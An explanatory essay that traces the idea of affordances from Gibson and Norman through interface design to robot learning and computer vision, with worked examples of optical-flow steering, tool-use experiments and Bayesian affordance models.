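In the article *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)* (1999), Norman recalls that Gibson used to spend time in La Jolla, California, where Norman enjoyed debating him for hours. Norman hated the idea of affordances at first, because he cared about how the mind processes information and Gibson dismissed the question. He came to accept affordances but never the rest of the theory. Later, on sabbatical in Cambridge, England, he struggled with British taps and doors, and wondered how people manage with tens of thousands of objects, many of which they meet only once. He decided that an object's appearance could supply the critical clues.

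McGrenere and Ho (2000), in *Affordances*, quote the passages in which Norman departed from Gibson. Norman wrote that the word refers to "the perceived and actual properties of the thing", mainly those that determine how someone could use it. In an endnote he added that affordances "result from the mental interpretation of things", based on past knowledge and experience. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares this with Koffka's demand character, the idea Gibson had rejected. The comparison is fair in that both men put the quality in the mind, although Koffka tied it to a person's needs and Norman to their knowledge.

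Norman's first example was a chair, which he said affords, or "is for", support. The phrase "is for" merges what the chair was designed to do with what it affords, two things Gibson had mostly kept apart. Norman immediately added that a chair can also be carried, so he still recognized other possible uses. But he was writing for designers, who usually want people to see the intended use first.

McGrenere and Ho illustrate the difference with a door that has no handle and no flat panel to push. For Gibson, the door affords opening to anyone who can open it. In Norman's original usage it doesn't, because nothing about the door shows how it opens.

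### A button that does nothing

William Gaver, who worked at a Xerox laboratory in Cambridge, sided with Gibson. In *Technology Affordances* (1991), he separated the possibility of an action from the information that suggests it. This gives four cases, shown here for a program that can print documents.

| | Something suggests the action | Nothing suggests the action |
|---|---|---|
| The action is possible | Perceptible affordance: a "Print" button that prints | Hidden affordance: a keyboard shortcut for printing that the screen doesn't mention |
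| The action is impossible | False affordance: the same button after the program has frozen | Correct rejection: a blank area that does nothing and that nobody clicks |

The frozen program shows how Gibson and Norman differ. The button looks the same as before, so it still has its affordance in Norman's 1988 sense. It has lost its affordance in Gibson's sense, because the user can no longer print. Gaver's "false affordance" isn't an affordance in Gibson's sense either, and McGrenere and Ho call the term problematic.

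Liao and Holz (2025) argue in *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* that Gibson's theory can't explain hidden and false affordances. That is too strong, since Gibson discussed an example of each, the glass-covered drop and the closed glass door, though his explanation has difficulties.

Gaver used the distinction to reinterpret an observation by his colleague Allan MacLean and others. They had given non-technical staff on-screen buttons that users could press, move and edit. The staff readily pressed the buttons but didn't try to change them. MacLean's group concluded that users needed a workplace culture that supported such tailoring. Gaver blamed the way the buttons were drawn. They appeared to stick out from the screen, which suggests pressing, but they also looked like solid single objects, so people had little reason to think of taking them apart. Both explanations are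 plausible, and we can't tell from the observation which is right.

Gaver also described "sequential" affordances, in which one action reveals the next. Someone who grasps a door handle and happens to press down feels it turn. Someone who grabbed the box in a Macintosh scrollbar would probably move it slightly and see that it could be dragged. The scrollbar in Smalltalk-80, an earlier system, gave no such help. Users had to move the cursor over the bar until the cursor became an arrow and then press a mouse button. Sequential affordances are the most Gibsonian part of his paper, because people learn by exploring and noticing, without a theory of how the interface works.

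Gaver went further and claimed that a well-drawn on-screen button hardly needs interpretation. He thought its meaning was directly available because its shading conveys depth by the same optical regularities as the shading on a real object. But the button has no depth, and the user's finger presses a mouse. The shading may show a bump, but users learn only from experience with software that the bump is for printing, much as people learn only from experience with a country's postal service that a red box is for mail. Gibson would not have called this perception direct either, since an on-screen button is a picture.

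### Norman's correction

By 1999 interface designers were writing things like "I put an affordance there" on an online discussion list that Norman read. He lost patience and told them they were misusing the word. He accepted much of the blame, saying he had meant "perceived affordances" all along and planned to correct the wording throughout his book.

Norman pointed out that a computer with a mouse affords clicking on every pixel of the screen. Drawing a button shows people where a click is worthwhile, but they could already click there. The cursor changing to a hand over a link is a convention, because users can still click anywhere. If the designer locked the mouse button everywhere else, that would change a real affordance. Norman also counted the scrollbar as a convention, since nothing about a screen requires people to drag a box down to move the text up.

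Norman was right about clicking, but his conclusion depends on how one describes the action. Most people who click on "Print" want a printed page. Clicking there produces one and clicking elsewhere doesn't, so the programmer who connected the button to the printer did give users something new they could do. The drawing only shows them that they can do it. Norman is also inconsistent about what to call the drawing. He first says that such displays are the perceived affordances, but later says that a picture suggesting an action is "neither real nor perceived" affordance. In the 2013 edition of his book, he introduced a separate word for such marks, "signifier".

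The confusion was well established by then. McGrenere and Ho reviewed 19 papers that used the word, most of them from the main conference on human-computer interaction. Eight used Gibson's meaning, six used Norman's and five used neither. One of those five applied "affordance" to an on-screen joystick. Another paper, on ways of moving around a large image, credited both Gibson and Norman with the view that an affordance is an aspect of a design that suggests how to use it, but only Norman held that view. The sample is small, and McGrenere and Ho chose some papers because they were available, but it shows that a citation of Gibson is poor evidence that a writer is using his idea.

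In *Affordances in Activity Theory and Cognitive Systems Engineering*, Albrechtsen, Andersen and colleagues (2001) wrote that the word "affordance" had attracted much attention in their field "for the last decade", which fits the dates of Norman's book and Gaver's paper. They wanted to supplement Gibson's theory, while Kaptelinin and Nardi (2012) proposed a different foundation for the affordances of technology, in which culture shapes what people can do. Liao and Holz reject direct perception. In their theory, people build an internal model of their surroundings and infer from it how likely an action is to succeed and how good the result would be. For example, a person could easily tap a stranger on the head but refrains because they expect it to go badly. Liao and Holz tested the theory with thought experiments, so it remains a proposal.

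### From menus to hammers

Robert St. Amant, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, extended the idea from people using interfaces to artificial agents. In *Planning and user interface affordances* (1999), he complained that nobody writing about interfaces had defined "affordance" unambiguously and concretely. He looked for a definition in AI planning, where a program represents each action by the conditions it requires and the effects it produces. To pick up a block, for instance, an agent must be in the same place as the block and have an empty hand.

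St. Amant defined affordances by their effect on the time or effort an action takes. Suppose a robot on wheels takes ten seconds to reach a block, but half the time the robot rolls away before it can grip the block. On average it needs two approaches, or 20 seconds. A brake cuts this to ten seconds, so St. Amant would count the brake as an affordance for picking up the block. A good match between the gripper and the block is another, because it makes the block easier to hold. He had a separate class for features that make it easier to find out whether an action is possible or has worked. A radio beacon that identifies an object as a block would belong there.

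This is close to Gaver's distinction between the possibility of an action and the information about it. St. Amant wrote that such affordances exist "for all agents, not only human ones". Costs also allow for degrees of affordance, whereas McGrenere and Ho read Gibson as treating a stair as either climbable or not. A drawback, which St. Amant admitted, is that almost anything can count as an affordance for something. He thought this was true of physical affordances too. He didn't build a system to test the scheme.

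Two years later he turned to hammers, saws and clamps. In a technical note, *The Use of Tools* (2001), he set out to build agents that could learn to use tools and interfaces that would draw on people's skill with them. He redefined affordances as "designed relationships" between a tool's physical properties and the abilities of its intended users. The note's reference list includes several works by Norman but none by James Gibson. The Gibson listed there is Kathleen Gibson, who co-edited a book on tools and human evolution.

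The words "designed" and "intended" make the maker's purpose part of the definition. Under it, a hammer's handle has an affordance because someone shaped it for a hand, but a stone that fits the hand equally well has none. The definition doesn't fit St. Amant's account of tools, since the same note includes the mechanics' joke that in an emergency any nearby object becomes a hammer. A shoe with a hard heel can drive a tack, though no shoemaker designed it to.

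Ideas continued to pass between software and physical tools. St. Amant's group built HabilisDraw, a drawing program in which pens and rulers stay on the page like objects on a workbench. Horton, St. Amant and colleagues (2010), in *Tool-based direct manipulation environments*, explain that users grasp a tool by holding down one mouse button and operate it by pressing the other. To describe such software, the group sorted tools by whether they change materials, measure, hold things steady or mark things out. *Tool Use for Autonomous Agents* (2005), another report from North Carolina State, applies the same four categories to an imaginary rescue robot that levers rubble aside with a pipe and splashes paint on the areas it has searched.

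The 2005 report also distinguishes the affordances of grasping a tool from those of applying it to something else. It uses the example of Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees had to push fruit out through a small hole with a rod. Only the straight end of the rod fit through the hole, but that end was also easier to hold. The chimpanzees all picked up the rod by the straight end and failed. Osiurak and colleagues later made much the same distinction between gripping a tool and using it, although they thought using it required reasoning.

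### What the 2003 survey counted as ecological

Bicici and St. Amant (2003), in *Reasoning About the Functionality of Tools and Physical Artifacts*, reviewed three decades of programs that reasoned about function. They separated systems that only observed objects from systems that interacted with them, then sorted each group by what the programs took into account. Some programs used only shape, while others added physics, causality, planning, motion or the room needed to swing a tool. For example, they classed Winston's work under shape and causality, and Connell and Brady's under shape, physics and causality. A third group held more abstract approaches, including Freeman and Newell's model of design.

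Only two of the 32 works in the classification appear under "ecological reasoning". St. Amant wrote both, and the one co-written with Thomas Horton describes a drawing program. Bicici and St. Amant wrote that they knew of no other examples.

Two researchers who knew Gibson's work looked for ecological approaches among the early programs and found none, which supports the view that those programs didn't come from Gibson. But the researchers had a reason to present their own approach as new, and their grasp of Gibson was uncertain. They credited the Gestalt psychologists with the idea that people directly perceive an object's use, and they attributed to Gibson the view that properties determine use "indirectly", which is nearly the reverse of his position. They also repeated the definition of affordances as designed relationships.

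Bicici and St. Amant noticed a problem with relying on design functions when they examined Cyc, a huge hand-written database of common-sense knowledge. The free version they tried could represent people using tools only for their intended purposes, so it could not represent someone opening a locked door with a credit card. They tried to add a general definition of tool use, but found the work so remote from real objects that they called it "armchair engineering".

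### An old method under a new name

Stark's own project adopted the vocabulary later. Her 1991 paper with Bowyer didn't cite Gibson, but Sutton and Stark did in *Function-Based Reasoning for Goal-Oriented Image Segmentation* (2008), writing that when a machine can perceive function visually, function-based vision is "consistent with Gibson's theory of affordances". Their version of GRUFF looked for areas that afford sitting and used them to guide its search for nearby surfaces that might support a sitter's back. It also used what it found to decide how to capture and divide up further images.

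"Consistent with" is a modest claim that describes the program's goal accurately but its method less accurately, since the program attached symbolic labels to surfaces and reasoned from them, as GRUFF had always done. The project had a new description of its aims 17 years after the first paper.

The chapter appeared in *Towards Affordance-Based Robot Control*, a volume that grew out of a seminar of the same name held in June 2006 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The seminar conveniently marks the point when "affordance" became the name of a research programme in robotics, though roboticists had begun using the idea slightly earlier. *Affordances for robots* (Horton, Chakraborty and St. Amant, 2012) lists one affordance-based system from 1999 and others from 2003 or later. It also distinguishes researchers who had drawn on Gibson from those who had reached compatible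 ideas independently.

The change of name came later still in computer vision. VisionBib's *Recognition by Function, By Use, Affordance*, a bibliography that runs from 1971 to 2024, lists no paper with "affordance" in its title before 2014, but 19 of the 23 papers from 2014 onward have it. Titles are a crude measure, and they miss Sutton and Stark's chapter, which used the word only in the text. The heading may also have attracted papers that used the fashionable term. It now also covers Freeman and Newell's 1971 paper, with the note "Not vision, but function analysis", so a student who started from this list could easily assume that the whole line of work began with Gibson.

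AI safety evaluators now use "affordances" to mean the tools, permissions and other resources that a model has, such as a web browser or the ability to run code. This meaning is closer to Gibson's than to Norman's, because a model with access to a password file has that affordance whether or not it has found the file.

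## How did roboticists make affordances something a machine can learn?

Most roboticists working on affordances had their robots act on objects and store what happened. This made affordances learnable, but it also gave the robots a kind of memory, which Gibson had excluded from perception. One of the first robots to follow his theory closely stored no such records. Andrew Duchon and Leslie Pack Kaelbling programmed it at Brown University with William Warren, the psychologist who conducted the stair and doorway experiments.

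### Steering without a map

Earlier mobile robots generally measured the distances to things around them, updated a central map and planned a path across it. In *Ecological Robotics*, Duchon, Warren and Kaelbling (1995) wanted to do without the map. They quoted a sentence from Turvey and colleagues' reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn and proposed changing the word "organisms" in it to "robots". The original sentence says that mobile organisms able to pick up the structure of light will see their surroundings and adjust what they do.

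Their robot had a base 12 inches across and a single camera 75 centimetres above the floor. It crept through a cluttered office at four centimetres per second. Four times a second, a program compared successive images to measure the optical flow, the speed and direction in which each patch of the image was drifting. The robot then followed what Duchon and colleagues called the balance strategy, turning so as to make the average flow equal on both sides of the focus of expansion. They gave this rule in words, but it amounts to

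$$F_L - F_R = k\,(w_L - w_R)$$

where $F_L$ and $F_R$ are the driving forces on the left and right of the robot, $w_L$ and $w_R$ are the average speeds of flow on each side, and $k$ is a constant. If the flow is faster on the left, the left side pushes harder and the robot turns right.

The rule works because nearby things drift across the view faster than distant things at the same angle. At the robot's speed, a chair leg 50 centimetres away and 30 degrees to the left drifts by about 2.3 degrees per second. A chair leg a metre away at the same angle on the right drifts half as fast, so the robot turns right without calculating either distance. The robot could also turn away from a well-textured wall only 40 centimetres straight ahead. The flow from such a wall is the same on both sides, but small errors in measuring it made the robot start turning one way, and the difference then grew.

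Duchon and colleagues also tried having the robot turn away from whatever it would hit soonest. The time to contact is

$$\tau = \frac{r}{v}$$

where $r$ is the angle between a point and the focus of expansion, and $v$ is the rate at which that angle grows. A point 10 degrees out that drifts by two degrees per second is five seconds away, whatever its distance. Both rules kept the robot away from furniture and from hands that the experimenters suddenly put in its path. The balance strategy was steadier. It took the robot straight through the middle of a gap, while the other rule made it dodge one side and then the other.

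The robot had trouble with textureless chair backs and the darkness under tables. Duchon and colleagues gave it two emergency reflexes, which made it stop and turn 90 degrees if it detected no optic flow or was less than a second from a crash.

The robot could also play a version of tag. Reversing the sign of the steering rule makes it turn towards the side with more flow, which keeps a moving target in the middle of its view. To approach the target gently, it adjusted its speed by

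$$\Delta(F_L + F_R) = k\,(\dot{\tau} + 0.5)$$

where $\dot{\tau}$ is the rate at which the time to contact changes. At a steady speed, $\tau$ falls by one second every second, so $\dot{\tau}$ is −1, the bracket is negative and the robot slows down. If it holds $\dot{\tau}$ at −0.5, it just touches the target. An experimenter moved a textured board around the office, and the robot caught it in 70% of chases, some of them three or four metres long. It was worse at escaping, since it had to reverse while facing its pursuer, and only 40% of its retreats stopped soon after the board stopped approaching. Duchon, Kaelbling and Warren (1998), in *Ecological Robotics*, extended the work to two robots and explored the methods further in simulation.

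The robot chose between these rules according to its "action mode", such as chasing or escaping. This preserves Gibson's view that affordances do not change with the observer's needs. In an example from the 1995 paper, a flower affords nourishment to a fly whether or not the fly is foraging, but only a foraging fly uses it.

These robots are as close to Gibson's account of vision as any machine described so far, since they had no map, no categories and no stored shapes. Marr's complaint that detecting an invariant is itself a hard computation still applies to them, because much of their computation went into measuring the flow. *Optical Flow Based Robot Navigation*, which describes the same balance strategy, reports that its program could hardly match any patches on the ground because the texture there was so fine that the program's smoothing step erased it.

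The robots also learned nothing, because the programmers had chosen the rules. Avoiding a chair is also very different from finding a use for one. Duchon and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem, noting that another animal of the same species may afford mating as well as escape, so an agent has to recognise several affordances and choose among them.

Gibson was clearly a source for the robots at Brown, but similar robots had appeared without much help from him. Rodney Brooks at MIT had been building robots from simple links between sensors and motors, on the principle that "the world is its own best model". Şahin and colleagues explain the resemblance by saying that Gibson and Brooks were both rebelling against theories that relied on modelling and inference.

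### Where is the climbability of a staircase?

Roboticists who wanted an exact definition of an affordance found that psychologists had produced several. Şahin and colleagues compare three of these with a fourth from outside psychology.

In 1992 Michael Turvey defined an affordance as a disposition, a property that shows only in the right circumstances. Salt is soluble even in a dry cupboard, but it dissolves only when it meets water, which has the matching property of being able to dissolve it. Likewise, a staircase is climbable, and climbing happens when it is combined with a person's matching ability to climb. On this definition the affordance belongs to the stairs, and Turvey called the person's ability an "effectivity".

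Thomas Stoffregen objected in 2003 that someone who perceives a property of the stairs learns nothing about themselves. They would still have to work out whether *they* could climb the stairs, and direct perception is supposed to avoid that kind of extra step. Stoffregen therefore assigned the affordance to the person and the stairs together, as a property that neither has alone. The objection is not decisive, because Turvey defined the disposition in terms of a matching property of the animal. For example, being climbable by someone with long legs is a property of stairs that already refers to the climber.

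Anthony Chemero's definition, also from 2003, makes an affordance a relation between a feature of the environment and an ability of the organism:

$$\text{Affords-}\varphi\,(\text{feature}, \text{ability})$$

Here $\varphi$ is the behaviour, such as climbing. An ability is more than a bodily measurement. Two people with equally long legs may differ in which steps they can climb if one has a stiff hip. This fits the finding by Konczak's group that adding flexibility and strength to leg length improved the prediction.

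In 2002, Mark Steedman described affordances in formal logic, leaving out perception. His scheme links a door to the actions of pushing and going through, and each action to its conditions and results. Pushing a closed door leaves it open, and going through requires an open door, so a planning program can infer that pushing comes first. The set of actions linked to a kind of object can grow through learning.

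Steedman's definition is the only one of the four that a planning program could use almost unchanged, but it doesn't explain how a robot would see that an object can be pushed. Turvey, Stoffregen and Chemero were trying to settle what an affordance *is*, which a robot builder can leave undecided. Şahin and colleagues concluded that none of the four definitions was an adequate basis for controlling a robot.

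### Lifting a can

Şahin's group worked at Middle East Technical University in Ankara and took part in a European project on robots that use affordances. In their 2007 definition, an affordance is an acquired relation between an effect and a pair consisting of an entity and a behaviour:

$$(\text{effect}, (\text{entity}, \text{behaviour}))$$

The entity is whatever the robot's sensors register before it acts, which may be a long list of raw readings and need not be a single object. The behaviour is one of the robot's own control routines, and the effect is the change it detects afterwards. If a robot lifts a black can with its right hand, it stores

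$$(\text{lifted}, (\text{black can}, \text{lift with right hand}))$$

This records one event and predicts nothing. Suppose the robot then lifts a blue can in the same way. It can merge the two records by keeping what the cans have in common:

$$(\text{lifted}, (\text{can of any colour}, \text{lift with right hand}))$$

The robot can now predict that it will be able to lift a green can, though it has never seen one. Şahin and colleagues call the cans an equivalence class, and link what the cans have in common to Gibson's invariants. Behaviours can form equivalence classes too. If lifting with the left hand has the same effect as lifting with the right, the robot can store "lift with either hand" and still lift a can if its right arm breaks.

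In other cases the entity and the behaviour can't be treated separately. An agent can cross a road by walking and a river by swimming, and both count as "traversed", but it can't swim across a road. The definition therefore pairs the entity with the behaviour before relating them to the effect.

Merging records is harder than the example makes it look. Şahin and colleagues include a failed attempt to lift a blue box with the left hand, and a robot with only these records couldn't tell whether the box or the hand caused the failure. The robot also has to know that a blue blob and a red blob rising in its view are the same effect before it can discover that the blue can and the red can are equivalent. Şahin and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem and leave it to later research. They also accept that general relations have exceptions. Balls roll, but the red ball on the table won't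 if it is glued down, so they propose a second system that learns about particular objects.

The order of the terms matters for planning. Classical planning programs organize information by action, with separate entries for walking and swimming. Şahin and colleagues organize it by effect, so a robot that needs to get across something can find both methods under one entry. They left planning for future work. *Predicting future object states using learned affordances* took a step towards it by using the same framework to predict what a robot would perceive after acting on an object.

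### The dog, the ball and the onlooker

Şahin and colleagues thought much of the disagreement over how to define affordances came from people switching between three perspectives without saying so. To illustrate these perspectives, they imagined a robot dog playing with a ball while an unseen person watches.

From the agent's perspective, the dog has learned that it gets a certain effect by pushing things like this ball. From the environment's perspective, the ball offers pushing to a dog and throwing to a human. From the observer's perspective, the dog and the ball together have the property that one can push the other. An observer's record also needs to include the agent:

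$$(\text{effect}, (\text{agent}, (\text{entity}, \text{behaviour})))$$

An observer who had watched several mice deal with stones could group the mice together in such records, and might then predict what a rat would do. Gibson took the observer's perspective when he wrote that a child must learn to perceive what things afford other people as well as herself.

Turvey's description of a staircase as climbable fits the environment's perspective, and Stoffregen's and Chemero's definitions fit the observer's. A robot has to act from the agent's perspective, so Şahin and colleagues put the relation inside the robot. They knew this would be controversial.

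### Learning which way is clear

The group tested part of the scheme on a wheeled robot in a room of boxes, balls and cylinders, first in simulation and then on the real machine. The robot had to learn "traversability", meaning whether it could drive in a given direction without something forcing it to stop. Traversability differs from obstacle avoidance because the robot can drive into a ball and push it away.

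A scanner produced an image of distances, which the program divided into a 30-by-30 grid. It took 39 measurements from each cell, or 35,100 in all. The robot then made one of seven movements, from a sharp left turn to a sharp right turn, and recorded whether it got through. After exploring 2,000 random arrangements, it predicted the outcome correctly in about 95% of 1,000 new ones.

In another test, the group trained the robot only on cylinders lying on their sides, which roll if the robot hits them from one direction but not from another. They then tested it on boxes, upright cylinders and balls, which were all new to it. The robot correctly predicted every time that the boxes and upright cylinders would block it, and its predictions were correct for 83% of the balls.

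The group also copied Warren and Whang's doorway study by placing two boxes in front of the trained robot with a gap between them. The narrowest gap it judged passable was clearly related to its own width. An experimenter who saw only the robot's answers would conclude that it responded to a body-scaled ratio, but the robot had no concept of a gap or of width, and it calculated no ratio. It had only learned from collisions that came from having a body of that size. This is a useful caution about the experiments on people, since a constant ratio in someone's judgements doesn't show that they perceive the ratio. (Warren and Whang's test with the raised floor is better evidence, because it changed the information that they thought people were using.)

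Only about 1% of the 35,100 measurements mattered, and most of those came from the part of the image the robot was about to drive towards. This closely resembles Eleanor Gibson's account of learning as narrowing "a vast manifold of (perceptual) information" down to the minimum that specifies the affordance. She held that infants find that information by mouthing, shaking and reaching for things and noticing what changes, and that they later do the same things with more control and a goal.

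How the robot learned fits the rest of her account less well. She denied that learning consists of associating a response with a stimulus, but the robot's program learned from 2,000 successes and failures which readings went with which outcome, and that seems to be association. The robot also finished exploring before it began learning, whereas an infant's discoveries affect what it tries next.

### Sticks, hooks and a hockey puck

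Bogoni and Bajcsy argued in 1992 that a machine must use an object to find out what the object can do. In 2003 Paul Fitzpatrick and colleagues had a robot arm poke and push four objects. The robot learned that a bottle rolls at right angles to its long axis, while a toy car rolls along its long axis.

Stoytchev applied the same idea to tools in *Learning the Affordances of Tools Using a Behavior-Grounded Approach*. The robot was an arm on a mobile base, and its tools were a straight stick, an L-shaped stick, a T-shaped stick and two versions with hooks. They resembled the tools that Wolfgang Köhler gave chimpanzees in the 1910s to see whether the animals could rake in fruit, though the robot worked with an orange hockey puck instead.

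The robot spent up to an hour with each tool. It held the tool by the handle, chose a movement at random and watched the puck through an overhead camera. It could extend its arm, pull it in, or slide it left or right, each by two or five inches, or it could reposition its wrist. If the puck moved, the robot added a row to an "affordance table" recording the grip, the movement, and where the puck started and ended up. Stoytchev called this stage "behavioral babbling". Like Eleanor Gibson's infants, the robot learned from the changes its own actions produced, but its choices never became more purposeful. Stoytchev listed more focused exploration as future work.

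The robot then had to move the puck to one of four goals. It looked up movements that had worked more than half the time, favoured those expected to bring the puck closest to the goal, and chose the one from the best fifth that required the least repositioning. The puck started from four positions for each goal, which gave 16 trials per tool. Two of the goals lay along the midline of the work surface, and the robot moved the puck to them every time with every tool. It had more trouble with the near and far goals.

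| Tool | Near goal (out of 4) | Far goal (out of 4) | All four goals (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stick | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| L-stick | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| L-hook | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| T-stick | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| T-hook | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The robot succeeded in 69 of the 80 trials. Most failures happened because it planned only one move ahead and knocked the puck out of reach. It never managed to bring the puck to the near goal with the stick. A person would turn the stick at an angle behind the puck and pull, but the robot's repertoire didn't include that movement, so it couldn't discover this use. Stoytchev notes that macaques have similar difficulty learning to push things away with a tool, a movement they don't normally make.

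In a second experiment, Stoytchev let the robot learn about the T-hook and then gave it an L-hook of the same colour, as if one of the hooks had broken off. The robot recognised tools only by colour, so it treated this as the old tool and tried to move the puck with the missing hook. The robot used only those rows of the table that had succeeded in more than half of their attempts. Every row started with one success in one attempt, so a single failure was enough to rule it out. The robot soon switched to the remaining hook and reached the goal in all 16 trials.

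That is impressively quick, but a robot that recognises tools by colour can't apply what it has learned about a red T-hook to a green one. Şahin and colleagues made this criticism of Stoytchev's earlier studies, and said that Fitzpatrick's group had also failed to connect how objects looked with how they behaved.

### Predicting from features

In 2008 Luis Montesano's group in Lisbon published a model that relates a robot's actions, the visible features of objects and the effects the robot observes. It uses a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by the probabilities of one given another. The robot estimates these probabilities by trying its actions on objects. It learns, for example, that balls move faster than cubes when it pushes them. Because this knowledge is about shape rather than a particular ball, it also applies to balls the robot has never touched. If colour doesn't affect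 the outcome, the model can learn to ignore it.

A network of this kind can answer several different questions, since the robot can fill in whichever variable it doesn't know. Suppose that a ball has rolled quickly after 18 of 20 taps but after only two of 20 light touches. If the robot is about to tap a ball, it can predict with 90% probability that the ball will roll quickly. If it instead sees a person make a ball roll quickly, and taps and touches are equally common, it can work backwards:

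$$P(\text{tap} \mid \text{fast}, \text{ball}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

Montesano's group used their model for imitation as well as for prediction and planning. If the model indicates that a person probably tapped a ball, a robot imitating them should tap it too. The formalism from Ankara also covers an object, an action and an effect, but it has no probabilities.

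The network can use only the features its programmers supply. If two balls look alike but one is full of lead, a model based on what the robot sees will make the same prediction for both. The robot has to push them to find the difference, and unless it can record weight or something correlated with it, the results will only make its predictions about balls in general less certain.

Montesano, Lopes and colleagues openly use the language of mental representation. In *A computational model of object affordances*, they write that an agent observing the effects of its actions can acquire "an internal representation of the way the world functions" relative to its own skills.

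### Can a robot store an affordance?

In 2007 Chemero and Turvey objected to this way of thinking, and to Şahin's formalism in particular. According to *Computational Models of Affordance in Robotics* (Zech, Haller and colleagues, 2017), they argued that a robot does not need stored representations to perceive Gibson's affordances. It needs only direct perception combined with dynamical modelling, which describes how an agent and its surroundings change together over time. The tag-playing robot fits this description fairly well.

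Şahin and colleagues had anticipated the charge in their paper. They argued that Gibson rejected the idea that a perceiver builds a general model of the world and then uses it to infer which actions are possible. Their robot stores only relations between its actions and their effects, so they saw no conflict with Gibson. Jamone, Bernardino and Santos-Victor (2018) similarly read him as holding that an observer perceives possible actions without constructing a detailed model of the world or reasoning about meanings.

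The reply answers only part of Gibson's position. According to Mace, Gibson also denied that memory contributes to perception, and a list of what happened with earlier cans is a memory by any ordinary standard. The reply works better for the robot that learned traversability. After training, that robot got its answer from a few hundred readings, without consulting its 2,000 records or identifying the objects in front of it. A generous Gibsonian might say that experience had tuned it to the right information.

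Greeno's argument against Vera and Simon also counts against putting the affordance inside the robot, and Stoytchev's broken tool shows why. When the hook was missing, the tool no longer afforded pulling on that side, but the row for pulling was still in the robot's table. The robot had stored an *expectation* about an affordance, which was wrong until a failed attempt corrected it. Şahin and colleagues could accept this without changing their programs, since they agree that the relation also exists between the robot and its surroundings.

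A few roboticists have kept closer to Gibson. *Systematizing Gibsonian affordances in robotics* argues that a Gibsonian research programme already exists, and takes its examples from legged robots whose controllers respond to information from the surroundings with little or no further processing. Engineers study how the robot's properties relate to the terrain's, then design controllers that provably let the robot take advantage of what the terrain affords. This approach is closer to the work at Brown than to Stoytchev's, because the engineers, rather than the robot, discover the relation.

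Such work is in the minority. Zech and colleagues found 1,980 publications on affordances and robots, and classified 146 that made major contributions. They concluded that most research "circumvents this problem of direct perception" by using an internal representation. They suggest that roboticists find the idea of an affordance helpful without feeling bound by Gibson's definition. Roboticists who use machine learning have a practical reason to depart from that definition, because learning programs usually start by extracting features from the data.

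Zech and colleagues want to agree with Gibson and say that their formal definition, which extends Chemero's, is compatible with direct perception. But the definition includes a term for an animal perceiving an affordance without specifying how the animal does so. They also write that perceiving a stone as something to hammer with requires knowing about hammering and needing a hammer. Making perception depend on a need is closer to Koffka's view than to Gibson's.

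Their figures show more clearly what roboticists took from the theory. Of the 146 models, 83 learned at least partly through the robot's own exploration, and 120 dealt with actions immediately available to a robot with a particular body and skills. James or Eleanor Gibson would have recognised both ideas. Roboticists gave much less attention to material and weight than to visible properties such as size and colour, although rigidity was one of Gibson's conditions for a seat. Gibson had also written that behaviour affords behaviour, but only 11 of the models included affordances created by an earlier action, such as opening a drawer so that someone can reach into it.

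## Can a machine see possible uses without first recognising the object?

Computer vision researchers have built programs that mark the places in a photograph where a person could sit, without naming anything in it. *In Defense of the Direct Perception of Affordances* (Fouhey, Wang and Gupta, 2015), offered as a tribute to Gibson, is the fullest test of the idea. The paper's programs mostly did better than programs that first identified the furniture or the direction its surfaces faced. But the paper's programs had learned from labels that other software calculated from the 3D shape of each room, so their training still depended on shape. Several recent systems are trained the same way.

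### Trying out an imaginary sitter

Fouhey and colleagues were arguing against the mediated approach, and two papers from 2011 show how that approach had developed since Stark and Bowyer's chair program. In *What Makes a Chair a Chair?*, Grabner, Gall and Van Gool (2011) started from a 3D model of a scene, built from a series of photographs or with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point. Their program placed a virtual seated figure at different places in the model and scored how well it fitted. It learned what a good fit looks like from a few chairs, and could then find places to sit on benches and sofas too.

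*From 3D Scene Geometry to Human Workspace* (Gupta, Satkin and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that estimates the geometry of a room from a single photograph, then looks for places where poses from motion-capture recordings would fit. If we picture the room as a grid of small cubes, a sitting pose requires some cubes to be empty, to make room for the body, and others to be solid, to support the hips. The program checks this template at each position in the room. A stool under a low shelf fails because the shelf is where the head would go.

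Neither program had to recognise an object as a chair, but both still needed its shape. Gupta and colleagues wrote that their work "revisits the principle of Gibsonian affordances". It keeps Gibson's idea that a seat is whatever fits a sitter's body, but drops his idea that people can see this without first working out the object's shape.

*Putting Humans in a Scene* (2019) argues that methods like Grabner's are hard to use in real-world scenes because they rely so heavily on complete 3D geometry. A robot can get the missing geometry by handling the object. The robot in *Prepare the Chair for the Bear! Robot Imagination* (2023) puts an object into different positions to reveal its hidden side, reconstructs it in 3D, and then simulates a person sitting on it to decide whether it is a chair and which way up it should stand.

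### What "direct" meant in 2015

Ullman had called a process direct if nobody can break it down into simpler psychological steps. Fouhey and colleagues adapted this for programs. They allowed any function that runs straight from the pixels to the affordances, however complicated, on two conditions. It must not calculate anything along the way that the designers chose in advance and that a person could read, such as a list of objects or a 3D model. And it must not go back and reason about its own answers, for example by adjusting neighbouring labels until they agree. The contrast is between

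$$y = f(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = g(h(x))$$

where $x$ is the photograph and $y$ is a map of where an action is possible. In the mediated version on the right, $h$ turns the photograph into categories or surface directions, and $g$ works out the affordances from those.

Mathematically, $g(h(x))$ is itself a function of $x$, so whether it counts as direct depends on whether people can interpret the output of $h$. A neural network passes the photograph through many layers, and one of them might encode something like the slope of a surface even if nobody designed it to. Fouhey and colleagues would still call the network direct. They argued that the layers are only a convenience for learning, since a shallow network can often do about as well. Ullman might not have accepted this, because he cared about whether a process has meaningful steps, not whether a programmer put them there.

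The set-up also differs from anything Gibson described because the programs received one still photograph at a time. Gibson's observers move, and much of the information he wrote about exists only while they are moving.

### Making the labels

The programs had to learn from examples, and nobody had a large collection of photographs with the places to sit marked on them. Existing labels weren't enough, because the label "couch" doesn't show which part a person can sit on, and a record of which surfaces face upwards doesn't show whether there is room above them.

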